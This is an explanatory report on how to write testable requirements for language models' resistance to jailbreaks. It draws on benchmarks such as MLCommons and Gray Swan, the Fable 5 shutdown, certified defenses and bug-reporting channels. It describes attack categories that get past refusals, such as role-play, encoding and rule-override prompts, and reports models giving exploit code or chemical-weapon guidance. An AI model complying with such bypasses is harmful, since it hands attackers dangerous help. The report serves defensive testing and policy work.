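# Writing testable robustness requirements for language model safety behavior

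## What makes a robustness requirement testable

A language model's safety behavior is how it handles harmful requests, such as by declining to explain how to make a nerve agent or pointing a suicidal user toward help. This behavior is robust if it holds when someone tries to break it. Developers, governments and buyers often state the requirement in one line, such as "the assistant shall be robust to jailbreaks". That line can't be tested as written, because two competent testers could follow it faithfully and reach opposite verdicts on the same product.

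### Safeguards, jailbreaks and how a test runs

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from giving harmful help. Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines certain requests. Filters are separate programs that check the model's inputs or outputs and block what they classify as harmful. Monitors look for patterns of misuse across conversations, which lets the developer close an account. Access controls limit who can use the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* groups such measures by function into system safeguards, which work against people who already have access, access safeguards, which keep out users who pose a threat, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two effective as new attacks appear.

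A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a system to give help its safeguards should withhold. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), built for the industry body MLCommons, illustrates the four steps of testing for one. First, the tester picks an attacker goal, meaning one harmful request. The benchmark has 264 goals, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. Second, an attack turns the goal into an altered prompt. Third, the system responds. Finally, a judge, which may be a person, a model or a rule, decides whether the response counts as a success for the attacker.

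The judge in this case is a group of language models that scores each response from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and separately on whether it materially helps someone carry it out. A 2 on either scale makes the response a violation for nine of the eleven kinds of harm; for privacy and sexual content, only the second scale counts. The attack success rate is the share of responses under attack, among those the judge evaluated, that are violations. Maple and colleagues also sent every request in its plain form as a baseline. Across eight models with downloadable weights, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack.

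Compared with human labels, the judge passed 16.4% of the violating responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as violating. If that second error rate had held throughout the benchmark, the average would have been at least about 38%, not 18.65%, so the judge must have had a lower false-alarm rate in the main run than on the labeled sample. Readers therefore cannot use the published error rates to correct the 18.65%, and Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise.

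### What engineers mean by "verifiable"

Requirements engineering turns what a customer needs into statements that a builder can meet and an inspector can check. Its international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), defines a requirement as a statement of a need together with its constraints and conditions, where a condition is something measurable. Not every such statement is verifiable. *Correlation of Types of Requirements to Verification Methods* (Bail, 2008) paraphrases an older standard from the engineering association IEEE, which calls a requirement verifiable if a finite, cost-effective process can show that the builder has met it. The *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023) from INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, focuses instead on the wording, which must allow verification to the satisfaction of whoever approves the system.

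For a kitchen appliance, the two definitions are equivalent in practice. *System Requirements Definition*, by Katz, Wheatcraft and Ryan, gives the example of a coffee maker whose "warm" setting must brew at 96°C, plus or minus 2°C. A thermometer reading shows whether the machine complies, so an approving authority has little left to decide. The book also recommends writing down the success criteria at the same time as the requirement. This is close to indispensable for language models, because the parties could otherwise argue about the criteria after seeing the result.

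The IEEE standard gives "the program shall never enter an infinite loop" as an example of an unverifiable requirement. Its verifiable example is that output shall appear within 20 seconds 60% of the time and within 30 seconds always. Meyer (2011), in *The charming naïveté of an IEEE standard*, objects to both examples. He points out that no finite set of tests covers every input in either case, and that an engineer can sometimes prove from a program's text that its loops end, so it can be reasonable to require "never". The 60% figure is also meaningless until someone states the probability assumptions behind it.

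Both objections also apply to jailbreaks. A proof would be the natural way to verify "never", but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that no existing defense for language models produces a system whose security can be analyzed formally, which leaves testing. A percentage from a test depends on which attacks the test includes, just as Meyer's 60% depends on which events the program has to handle.

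Sometimes a test can suggest that a system fails a requirement but cannot show that it complies. Bail's example is a requirement that a system run for an average of 60 days between failures. He recommends that the customer and developer agree beforehand on the operating scenarios, the method of analysis and the level of confidence. A jailbreak requirement needs the same kind of agreement. A finite test procedure will not prove the system secure, but it can determine whether the system has met the requirement, provided that both sides accepted the procedure beforehand.

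### What "robust to jailbreaks" leaves open

NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement* uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for goals, so "The assistant shall be robust to jailbreaks" is worded as a requirement. But NASA's checklist includes "robust" and "safe" among the words that make a requirement unverifiable.

Suppose that one tester connects directly to the model without its filters, tries each harmful request once in altered form, and counts every reply that is not a refusal. Another spends a week on the finished consumer product and counts only replies that a criminal could use. The first may report a failure on one in five requests, and the second a single successful attack in the whole week. Both tests are consistent with the requirement as written. People also disagree about how much a single bypass should count. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive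 to suspend access* (2026), the company disabled its Fable 5 model for all customers in June 2026 after a US directive that it understood to rest on one jailbreak. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model was back by 1 July with a new filter.

Attacks on machine learning models used to be easier to study. In the standard problem for image classifiers, as Rando and colleagues describe it, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255, and the attack succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. That bound was artificial, but everyone could test against it. For language models, researchers almost always allow any input, and deciding whether an output is harmful takes judgment.

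Rewording a vague requirement does little by itself to make it testable. The AI Security Institute advises developers to start from a usage policy, such as a ban on malicious cyberattacks, and turn it into a requirement that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. It also recommends adding the threat actors and the assumptions, which helps, but the requirement still doesn't define what counts as a pass. The institute instead has developers weigh all the evidence at the end and justify a conclusion. This is a defensible way to run a safety review, but it leaves people to argue about what is sufficient after the evidence is in. Bail has a similar problem with "the system shall incorporate anti-tamper features", which he revises so that the system must "detect, resist, and create a log of" all attempts to change its code. An inspector can check the log, but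 "resist" is as vague as the original wording.

NASA and INCOSE both advise against writing the solution into a requirement without good reason. A requirement for a particular safeguard, such as "the product shall include an input filter", is easy to verify by inspection, but a filter that catches nothing would satisfy it.

A precisely defined requirement can still be hard to meet. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking with the Purple Problem*, from 2024, replaced "harmful output" with an exact rule that the output must not contain the word "purple". The rule worked well as a test, but every existing defense that the study examined, whether it used further training or input processing, failed to enforce it once attackers adapted to the defense and had more computing power.

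### The eight things to fix

A testable version of the sentence has to settle eight matters.

1. The system under test is the exact model, safeguards, settings and access tier to which the requirement and its results apply. An example would be "version 4.1, behind the filters in force on 1 March, at default settings, in the free public app". Developers sometimes update their systems without notice, as Rando and colleagues point out, so a product name is not enough.

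2. The harm is the kind of help that the safeguards must withhold, spelled out as a list of attacker goals: say, forty requests for help with spreading a dangerous pathogen, written by specialists. The choice matters a great deal. On plain requests, Maple and colleagues measured unsafe responses in 1.56% of cases for violent crimes and 20.31% for sexual content.

3. The attacker's access and knowledge cover what the attacker can reach and what the attacker knows about the defense. In the MLCommons benchmark the attacker sends one prompt and sees one response; someone who holds the model's weights could retrain it instead. The requirement must also state whether the test uses static attacks, which the tester fixes beforehand, or an adaptive attacker, who learns about the defense and changes the attack to beat it.

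4. The attack budget limits what the tested attacker may spend, in attempts, hours, money or computation. "At most 100 attempts per goal" is a budget. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with one attempt would succeed 1% of the time and an attacker with 100 attempts about 63% of the time.

5. What counts as success needs both a definition and a judge to apply it. Maple and colleagues found studies that count any reply without an explicit refusal, studies that count any substantive attempt to answer, and studies that count only replies which fulfill the harmful objective. A friendly, rambling answer with no usable content is a success by the loosest of these definitions and a failure by the strictest.

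6. The statistic is the number that the tester computes from the verdicts. Take 100 attacker goals with ten attempts at each, and 50 successes in all. The attack success rate per attempt is 5%. Per goal it is 50% if every success fell on a different goal, and 5% if all of them fell on the same five.

7. The pass rule turns the statistic into a verdict, and has to allow for chance. With a limit of 1%, two successes in 300 independent attempts give an observed rate of 0.67%, which passes if the rule looks only at the observed rate. If the rule demands 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, the same result fails, because the upper bound is about 2.1%.

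8. Coverage is how much of the space of techniques, harms, languages, input types and deployments the test has sampled. The MLCommons benchmark drew attacks from all eight categories of its own classification, though it left one category out of the analysis because of a fault in the judge. It used single text prompts only, so its results do not extend to long conversations, images or models that operate other software.

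A system that refuses every request would meet any limit on jailbreaks but be useless. The buyer therefore also needs a limit on false refusals, which are harmless requests that the safeguards block. For example, the system might be allowed to refuse at most 2% of a fixed set of ordinary chemistry questions. This should be a separate requirement, because INCOSE wants each statement to cover a single quality and a product may well pass one and fail the other. With all its definitions written out, the original one-line sentence may take up a page or more.

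### Which quantity to limit

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about what to require. One view is that the requirement should allow no bypass at all, at least for the gravest harms, where even one success may be unacceptable. Another is that it should set a maximum success rate on a standard set of attacks, so that buyers can compare products and developers can track progress. A third is that safeguards should pass if breaking them takes more than a stated amount of time, skill or money. Testers then measure the resources an attacker needs, which the other approaches fix in advance. The fourth is that the requirement should limit capability gain, meaning what a successful jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow.

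## The case for allowing no jailbreaks at all

In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's two newest models after learning of one reported jailbreak. The episode is a good test of the view that a requirement should allow no jailbreaks, because officials acted on something close to that standard and then had to decide what would satisfy them.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

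On Friday 12 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned White House officials about the finding, Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS. Officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that the company then had 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

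According to PBS, officials worried that users could enter prompts that got around the safeguards against cyberattacks and bioweapons. Taken literally, that concern can be resolved only by a model whose safeguards nobody can get around. David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI adviser, was milder, and Fortune (2026) reported that he hoped Anthropic would remedy the issue so that Fable could return. The exact standard is unclear because, according to Anthropic, the directive gave no specifics. The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the directive. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos.

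Anthropic replied that day that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already public vulnerabilities that other available models could find without a jailbreak. Outside and internal testers had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic defines as one that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities (it gives no numerical cut-off). Anthropic suspected that no developer could currently achieve perfect resistance, and argued that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if done across the industry. Fortune (2026) later reported that officials were not persuaded and maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities.

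Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, but some people outside the company supported it too. Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request; Willison (2026) quotes an Atlantic article in which she says that Anthropic was not paying her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that Fable refused to review flawed code for security problems but agreed to repair it, and that the researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. She doesn't think this was a jailbreak. Defenders need a model that can repair code, and she thinks nobody can remove that ability without making the model worse at defense. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls.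 Kahn also gives the opposing argument that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for targets.

Requiring zero jailbreaks doesn't settle the disagreement about what counts as success, because somebody still has to define a jailbreak.

By the end of June, Anthropic had run its own comparison, in which several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and all eight models it tried reproduced the one exploit demonstration. It had also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false refusals during routine coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable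 5".

Blocking "over 99%" still leaves some failures, so the government approved a product whose developer openly reported a failure rate above zero for the same technique that had caused the shutdown. Anthropic says that what still gets through lacks the detail to help an attacker, which may well be true. Its account does not include the threshold officials applied.

### Why someone might still insist on zero

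The best argument for allowing no jailbreaks is that some harms are so large that one success is too many. Suppose safeguards stop 99.99% of attempts to get usable help with a pandemic pathogen, and people make 50,000 such attempts in a year. We would expect five to succeed, and any one of them could contribute to a pandemic. Whoever finds a working jailbreak can also share it, so the first success may lead to many more. There is some evidence that such attackers exist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, and that some former members said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons.

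An allowed failure rate can also look like permission. If a contract allows successful attacks on 1% of attacker goals and attacks succeed on 0.8% in testing, the supplier has complied. It can decline to repair the jailbreaks that make up the 0.8%, and after an incident it can point out that the customer agreed to them.

A third attraction of a rule that treats any jailbreak as a breach is that officials can act before the parties agree on how serious it is. On 12 June the two sides disagreed about how serious the finding was, and Anthropic needed more than two weeks to review the evidence with the government.

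Supporters could concede that nobody can verify in advance that a product has no jailbreaks, and still want a rule against them that testing could only show a product had broken. So far, though, nearly every product breaks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, using combinations of simple public techniques. (They call a jailbreak universal if it works consistently across a wide variety of harmful requests, again without a numerical cut-off.) A product that can be jailbroken in minutes and one that takes thousands of hours to jailbreak would both fail, so buyers could not use the rule to choose between them.

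A supporter might answer that if no model can meet the rule, nobody should offer models with these capabilities to the public. This position is coherent, but it is a decision about release, and a developer doesn't need a robustness test to carry it out.

### Why no test can confirm it

"No jailbreak exists" is a claim about every possible input. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, set out the logic for ordinary software. One working exploit refutes the claim that a program is safe, but only a proof could establish it, however many attacks have failed. A more skilled attacker, human or AI, finds existing exploits sooner, but even that attacker's failure to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

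In practice, a tester cannot try every possible input to a model, even though the model's maximum input length makes the number of inputs finite. Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>100</sup> different prompts of just 20 tokens.

Jailbreaks are harder to verify than the software exploits in Kang and Kim's argument. A mechanical check settles whether an exploit worked, but a judge has to decide whether a jailbreak did, and judges make mistakes. Even a refutation is therefore open to dispute, as the Amazon finding was. An unsuccessful search still provides some evidence, and how much is a statistical question.

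### What the proofs cover

Rando and colleagues found no defense that allows formal analysis of a whole language model system, but researchers have proved narrower guarantees. The clearest example is erase-and-check, a defense against attacks that add text to a harmful request (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023, *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*).

Suppose an attacker may append up to 20 tokens to a request. The defense runs a filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to 20, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. One of these versions must be the original request, so if the filter catches that request in its plain form, the system will also catch it with any suffix of up to 20 tokens. No amount of testing could give the same assurance about suffixes that nobody has invented yet.

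The guarantee can't be better than the filter, though. A filter built from the model Llama 2 caught 92% of a set of harmful requests in plain form, so the certificate covers that 92%. The other 8% could get through without any attack. A filter that Kumar and colleagues trained for the purpose caught every request in the set, but that doesn't prove it would catch others. The Llama 2 filter also blocked 3% of safe prompts, and the trained filter blocked 2%.

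The number of checks rises steeply as the attacker gets more freedom. Defending against a suffix of up to 20 tokens takes 21 checks. If the attacker can scatter tokens anywhere, the defense has to try deleting every combination of tokens that might have been added, which takes about 167,000 checks for a prompt of 100 tokens with at most three of them added.

Other certificates have similar limits. SmoothLLM makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a set number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested that assumption and found that attack success falls off gradually instead of dropping to zero, so it offers a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026)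 certifies a model against all variants of a prompt that change up to a set number of tokens. In its experiments, the success rate of one family of automated attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

Many jailbreaks have no added part to remove, because they are fluent text whose harmful content is in the meaning of the whole. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 publicly circulating jailbreaks of this sort and ran them against six models with downloadable weights. The attack success rate was the same however much text erase-and-check deleted. The proof is correct but doesn't apply to these prompts, because deleting the end of one never uncovers a plainly harmful request. If Moussouris describes the Amazon finding correctly, it was an ordinary request with nothing to delete, and a developer with a valid certificate could have ended up in the same position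 as Anthropic.

Certificates make it reasonable to require that a narrow class of attacks never succeed. A buyer could require the filter to flag every request on a fixed list, even when an attacker appends any suffix of up to 20 tokens, and the supplier could prove that it does.

Other researchers have tried to prove that perfect safeguards are impossible. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) assume a model that can produce any finite string of text. They prove that a filter can stop every forbidden output and let every permitted one through if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always answers correctly whether a given output breaks it. A ban on listed phrases is decidable. Undecidable policies include a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run and a ban on text that would lead an idealized reader, who follows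 instructions exactly, to do harm. For policies like these, any filter that stops every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

This result rules out only the combination of zero jailbreaks and zero false refusals. Zero jailbreaks alone is still possible, since a system that refuses everything achieves it. The result also sets no minimum for the average error rate, because infinitely many possible mistakes may still be very rare in use.

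The other impossibility results depend on assumptions of their own:

- Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show that for some models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They rely on standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, and they prove that such models exist, which is different from showing that any product on sale is one.
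- *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) concerns defenses wrapped around a model. None can remove every failure if it preserves the model's usefulness and is continuous, which roughly means that it treats similar prompts similarly.
- *Mission Impossible* (2024) derives the inevitability of jailbreaks from a statistical model of training, and concedes that the model may not fully cover conversations with several turns.
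- *Jailbreak Paradox* (2024) argues that there can be no perfect jailbreak detector unless alignment has a fixed, deterministic definition.

A requirement that names a fixed, automatic judge comes close to supplying the definition that the last condition calls for. Perfection is then possible in principle, but only as measured by that judge, so a product could pass and still help an attacker.

None of these results establishes how often a real system fails, so a developer whose product fails on 5% of attacker goals can't use them as an excuse for not reaching 0.1%. Amer and colleagues call it a moral failure to cite impossibility to avoid responsibility. They recommend that policies of this kind state a tolerated error rate, along with the use and the adversary for which it is set.

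### What can be required about known jailbreaks

A requirement can keep part of the zero rule by applying it only to known jailbreaks. A tester can check "No jailbreak on this list still works" by trying each entry, because the list is finite.

A major model failed this requirement in 2026, so it is worth writing down even though it may sound too weak. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, examined the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, report that the model refused 100% of direct harmful requests, on subjects including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. FAR.AI then tried a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged 100% of the time, took about 15 minutes of effort and required only the ability to send the model a prompt.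 Two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes and required more control over what the model receives, each succeeded 99.6% of the time. DeepSeek could have found the first problem before release by testing the model against jailbreaks that were already public.

The weights of V4-Pro are also available to download. DeepSeek could add a filter to its own service, but it can't repair the copies other people hold. Open-weight models therefore have to be checked for known jailbreaks before release, because a deadline for later repairs would cover only the hosted version.

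For a hosted product, a buyer could ask for something like the following, where the numbers are only illustrations:

1. Before each release, a tester replays every jailbreak on a dated list that covers the product and its predecessors, against 50 fixed attacker goals with three attempts at each. None may succeed.
2. The developer blocks any newly confirmed jailbreak within seven days of receiving the report, or switches off the affected function until it has done so.
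3. Anyone can report a jailbreak at any time of year and receives a reply from a person within two working days.

An inspector can verify from dated records whether a repair deadline was met, if everyone agrees when the period starts. In the Fable case, for example, eighteen days passed between the directive and the end of the controls, but Kahn writes that it remains unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic, so the public record does not show the time from report to repair. A seven-day deadline may also be too long for some jailbreaks and needlessly short for others, which is one reason Anthropic has proposed a severity scale.

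The other two requirements depend on the reporting channel, because without one a developer can comply by not finding out about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of liability already gives companies a reason to avoid finding out, since a record of known risks could help someone sue them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. He and Gleave also tried the feedback buttons in Google's product and got no acknowledgement. An inspector could test any channel by sending an unannounced report and timing the answer.

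Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, as of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, both companies require researchers to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement, and they grade submissions by unpublished criteria. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without a nondisclosure agreement, and researchers may tell other affected developers about the jailbreaks they find.

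Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year and let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a repair or a reasonable wait. In the longer run, they propose an independent clearinghouse modeled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. It would grade submissions, notify every affected developer and publish each model's repair times. Publishing repair times would be especially useful to buyers, who would no longer have to rely on the developer's own records. Both writers find and report jailbreaks, so they have a stake in better reporting channels, but others can easily check the gaps they describe.

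Fixing a jailbreak can disrupt legitimate work. Moussouris complains in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the new filter sends routine coding and debugging work to a weaker model, and Anthropic concedes that it flags harmless requests more often. A deadline for repairs therefore also needs a limit on false refusals, or the quickest way to comply will be to block the whole subject.

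"Repaired" is also a matter of degree. Suppose that a new filter stops a known jailbreak in 99.5% of attempts. If the 150 attempts in the replay test above were independent, the jailbreak would still succeed at least once in about 53% of test runs, so the same product could fail one run and pass the next. A buyer who wants a consistent verdict has to specify how low a jailbreak's success rate must be before it counts as repaired.

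## The case for a maximum success rate on a standard set of attacks

A limit such as 1% means little until both sides agree what it is 1% of. Supporters of a standard test want every product to face the same attacker goals and attacks, under the same rules for what counts as success. In a crash test, similarly, a laboratory drives each car into the same barrier at the same speed, so buyers can compare cars even though few real accidents match the test. A jailbreak test takes a lot of work to build, but a computer can then run it and score the responses, so a developer can repeat it after every update.

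Without a standard, developers choose which tests to report. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, cite a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, of which only 12 had been used on leading models by March 2024. They also point out that the UK's AI institute reported results for five models without naming them, so the results can't help anyone choose a model. MLCommons similarly complains that organizations test jailbreaks with different informal collections of attacks, so they cannot reproduce each other's results or justify their coverage to an auditor.

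Supporters need not believe that a low rate makes a product secure. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) introduced the first version of the MLCommons benchmark in *AILuminate Security*. They say jailbreaks "cannot be prevented entirely", wording they take from a forthcoming update to an international standard. They want a measurement that a company can repeat, with thresholds that trigger a reassessment or a rollback when the results get worse.

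### The benchmarks of 2024

Three benchmarks from 2024 each standardized a different part of the test. HarmBench, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, provided a common framework for comparing automated attacks and models' refusals, with a classifier trained to judge the responses. JailbreakBench, by Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, fixed the set of harmful requests, the assumptions about the attacker and the test settings, and required researchers to publish the attacks they submitted. StrongREJECT, by Souly, Lu and colleagues, scores how specific and convincing a response is as well as whether the model refused, because yes-or-no scoring counts a useless response as a successful attack if the model doesn't refuse.

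One benchmark name can refer to different tests. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, the original benchmark wraps its harmful requests in 16 attack methods. Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard also reports HarmBench results, but it uses the 400 requests without any attack method and has a different judge. A contract that limits unsafe responses "on HarmBench" could therefore refer to either version. The AIMS Lab also marks the HELM version as saturated, which usually means that scores are too close together to distinguish the models.

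MLCommons built its own benchmark in stages. Version 0.5, in October 2025, compared each system's responses to plain and attacked versions of the same requests. Version 0.7, in February 2026, was a classification of single-prompt attacks by how they work, with rules that put each attack in exactly one category, and did not include a benchmark. Version 1.0 combined the two and is the most fully documented test of its kind.

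### How MLCommons runs its test

Maple and colleagues chose the systems by a fixed rule. They took open-weight chat models available through the cloud service Together AI, split them into two groups at 31 billion parameters, and ranked each group by the previous month's downloads from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They worked down each list, taking at most one model per vendor. This produced ten systems, but two were lost when Together AI changed its offering, leaving three smaller models and five larger ones.

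The 264 attacker goals, which MLCommons calls seed prompts, came from a public practice set of about 12,000. The team ran the practice set on twelve systems and kept the prompts that drew an unsafe response from at least two, as evidence that the request could elicit something harmful. It favored those that most systems handled safely, because a jailbreak can only break a safeguard that was working. Two reviewers then picked 24 short, direct requests for each of the eleven hazards. This is a reasonable way to choose goals for testing attacks, but it means the plain-prompt results don't estimate how often ordinary users see unsafe responses.

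The team implemented twelve attacks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. Many attacks are adjustable, so the team tried the documented options on about 15 separate prompts and three models, and kept whichever worked best. The attacks are static, so the results don't cover attackers who adapt to the system they are attacking. The team sent the plain and attacked prompts to each system under the same settings, with no follow-up messages.

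The automated judge first checks for a clear refusal, which counts as safe. It decodes any response written in a cipher or otherwise disguised, then scores it separately for treating the act as acceptable and for materially helping with it. A response that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it therefore still counts as a violation.

People labeled 859 responses to calibrate the judge. Nine reviewers independently labeled 40 of them, with reliability scores of 0.88 for the final verdict and 0.54 and 0.63 for its two component scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. A single reviewer labeled the other 819, so the judge was calibrated largely to one person's reading of the rules. Its false alarm rate on this sample was high partly because Maple and colleagues had tuned it to miss as few harmful responses as possible.

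Finally, each system gets a grade. To earn the top grade, Excellent, a system must give violating responses to at most 0.1% of prompts. A system that gave only safe responses would miss this grade if the judge wrongly flagged more than 0.1% of them. The other grades depend on how a system's violation rate compares with that of a fixed reference system. If the reference rate were 10%, a system would be Very Good at up to 5%, Good between 5% and 15%, Fair from 15% to just under 30%, and Poor at 30% or more. Comparing systems removes some of the judge's error, since the judge makes many of the same mistakes on all of them. But "Good" means only that a system is about as safe as the reference, and the buyer still has to decide whether the reference is safe enough.

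### The resilience gap

The headline figure is the resilience gap, which is the share of non-violating responses to plain prompts minus the share under attack. For all eight systems together it was 7.57 percentage points, which is the same as the rise in unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. The gap varied widely by hazard, as these results from Maple and colleagues show:

| Hazard | Unsafe, plain prompts | Unsafe, under attack | Gap (points) |
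|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

The systems were safest on plain requests about violence and weapons, and attacks made the most difference on those same hazards. Under attack, the results for all eleven hazards were within eight points of each other. Plain-prompt results alone would have badly misled a buyer about which subjects were well protected. The plain-prompt figures also rest on few responses. With 24 goals and eight systems, 1.56% is three responses out of 192.

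Attacks that used role-play or ready-made templates drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that asked for the answer in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encodings, direct commands to ignore the rules, and small changes to the text each drew unsafe responses between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time.

Model size also seems to matter, though eight systems are too few to be confident. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. If the overall figure of 7.57 weights all eight systems equally, the five larger ones averaged slightly below zero, so 7.57 describes neither group well.

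Three of the larger systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. They may be robust, but Maple and colleagues list other possible explanations, and their data cannot show which is correct. A system may misinterpret a disguised request and give a harmless reply by accident. The judge may miss an unsafe answer because it is disguised. Or the system may detect the form of a known jailbreak and refuse regardless of the content.

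A product that passes because it cannot follow a complicated prompt could start to fail after an upgrade makes it more capable. A product that passes because it refuses anything resembling a jailbreak has a working safeguard, but a new format might get past it. To distinguish the two, testers could send harmless requests in the same disguises as the attacks. Proper answers would show that the system understands the format and isn't refusing on sight, nonsense would suggest that it doesn't understand the format, and refusals would suggest that it recognizes the format. A person would still have to read the disguised answers to rule out a mistake by the automated judge.

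DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the most awkward case for supporters of an average rate. In May, FAR.AI found that an old public jailbreak worked on it every time. This doesn't contradict the MLCommons result, because the tests used different goals and MLCommons does not disclose whether its attack set includes anything like that jailbreak. Either way, an average could hide such a weakness. If a system always fell to one of eleven attacks and never to the other ten, and each attack supplied an equal share of the prompts, its attack success rate would be 9.1%, less than half the average across the eight systems.

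### Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis

MLCommons has not yet tested closed commercial models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from a company that tests AI models, does cover them. Two of its benchmarks measure safeguards against helping with chemical and biological weapons, using both single prompts and longer conversations. Each covers 54 models and reports the chance of a break within one attempt. Three models released in mid-November 2026 had these results:

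| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These figures and the 17.85% that MLCommons measured for weapons come from different goals, attacks and judges, so comparing them doesn't show whether closed models are several times safer.

A buyer who cites the tracker should also state whether "within one attempt" means within one message or one conversation. Gray Swan counts each user message as an attempt in its public attack competitions, but an attack that unfolds over a conversation takes several messages. The buyer should also state how many attempts they are worried about, because a 1.4% chance of success per attempt would become about a 51% chance of at least one success over 50 attempts if the attempts were independent.

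Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index on 1 December. The index rewards models for answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that applies common jailbreak techniques. One of the public tests is adapted from FORTRESS. Its developer, Scale Labs, argues that researchers too often test jailbreaks and false refusals separately. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and it leaves out subjects such as bias, where the right response is a matter of judgment.

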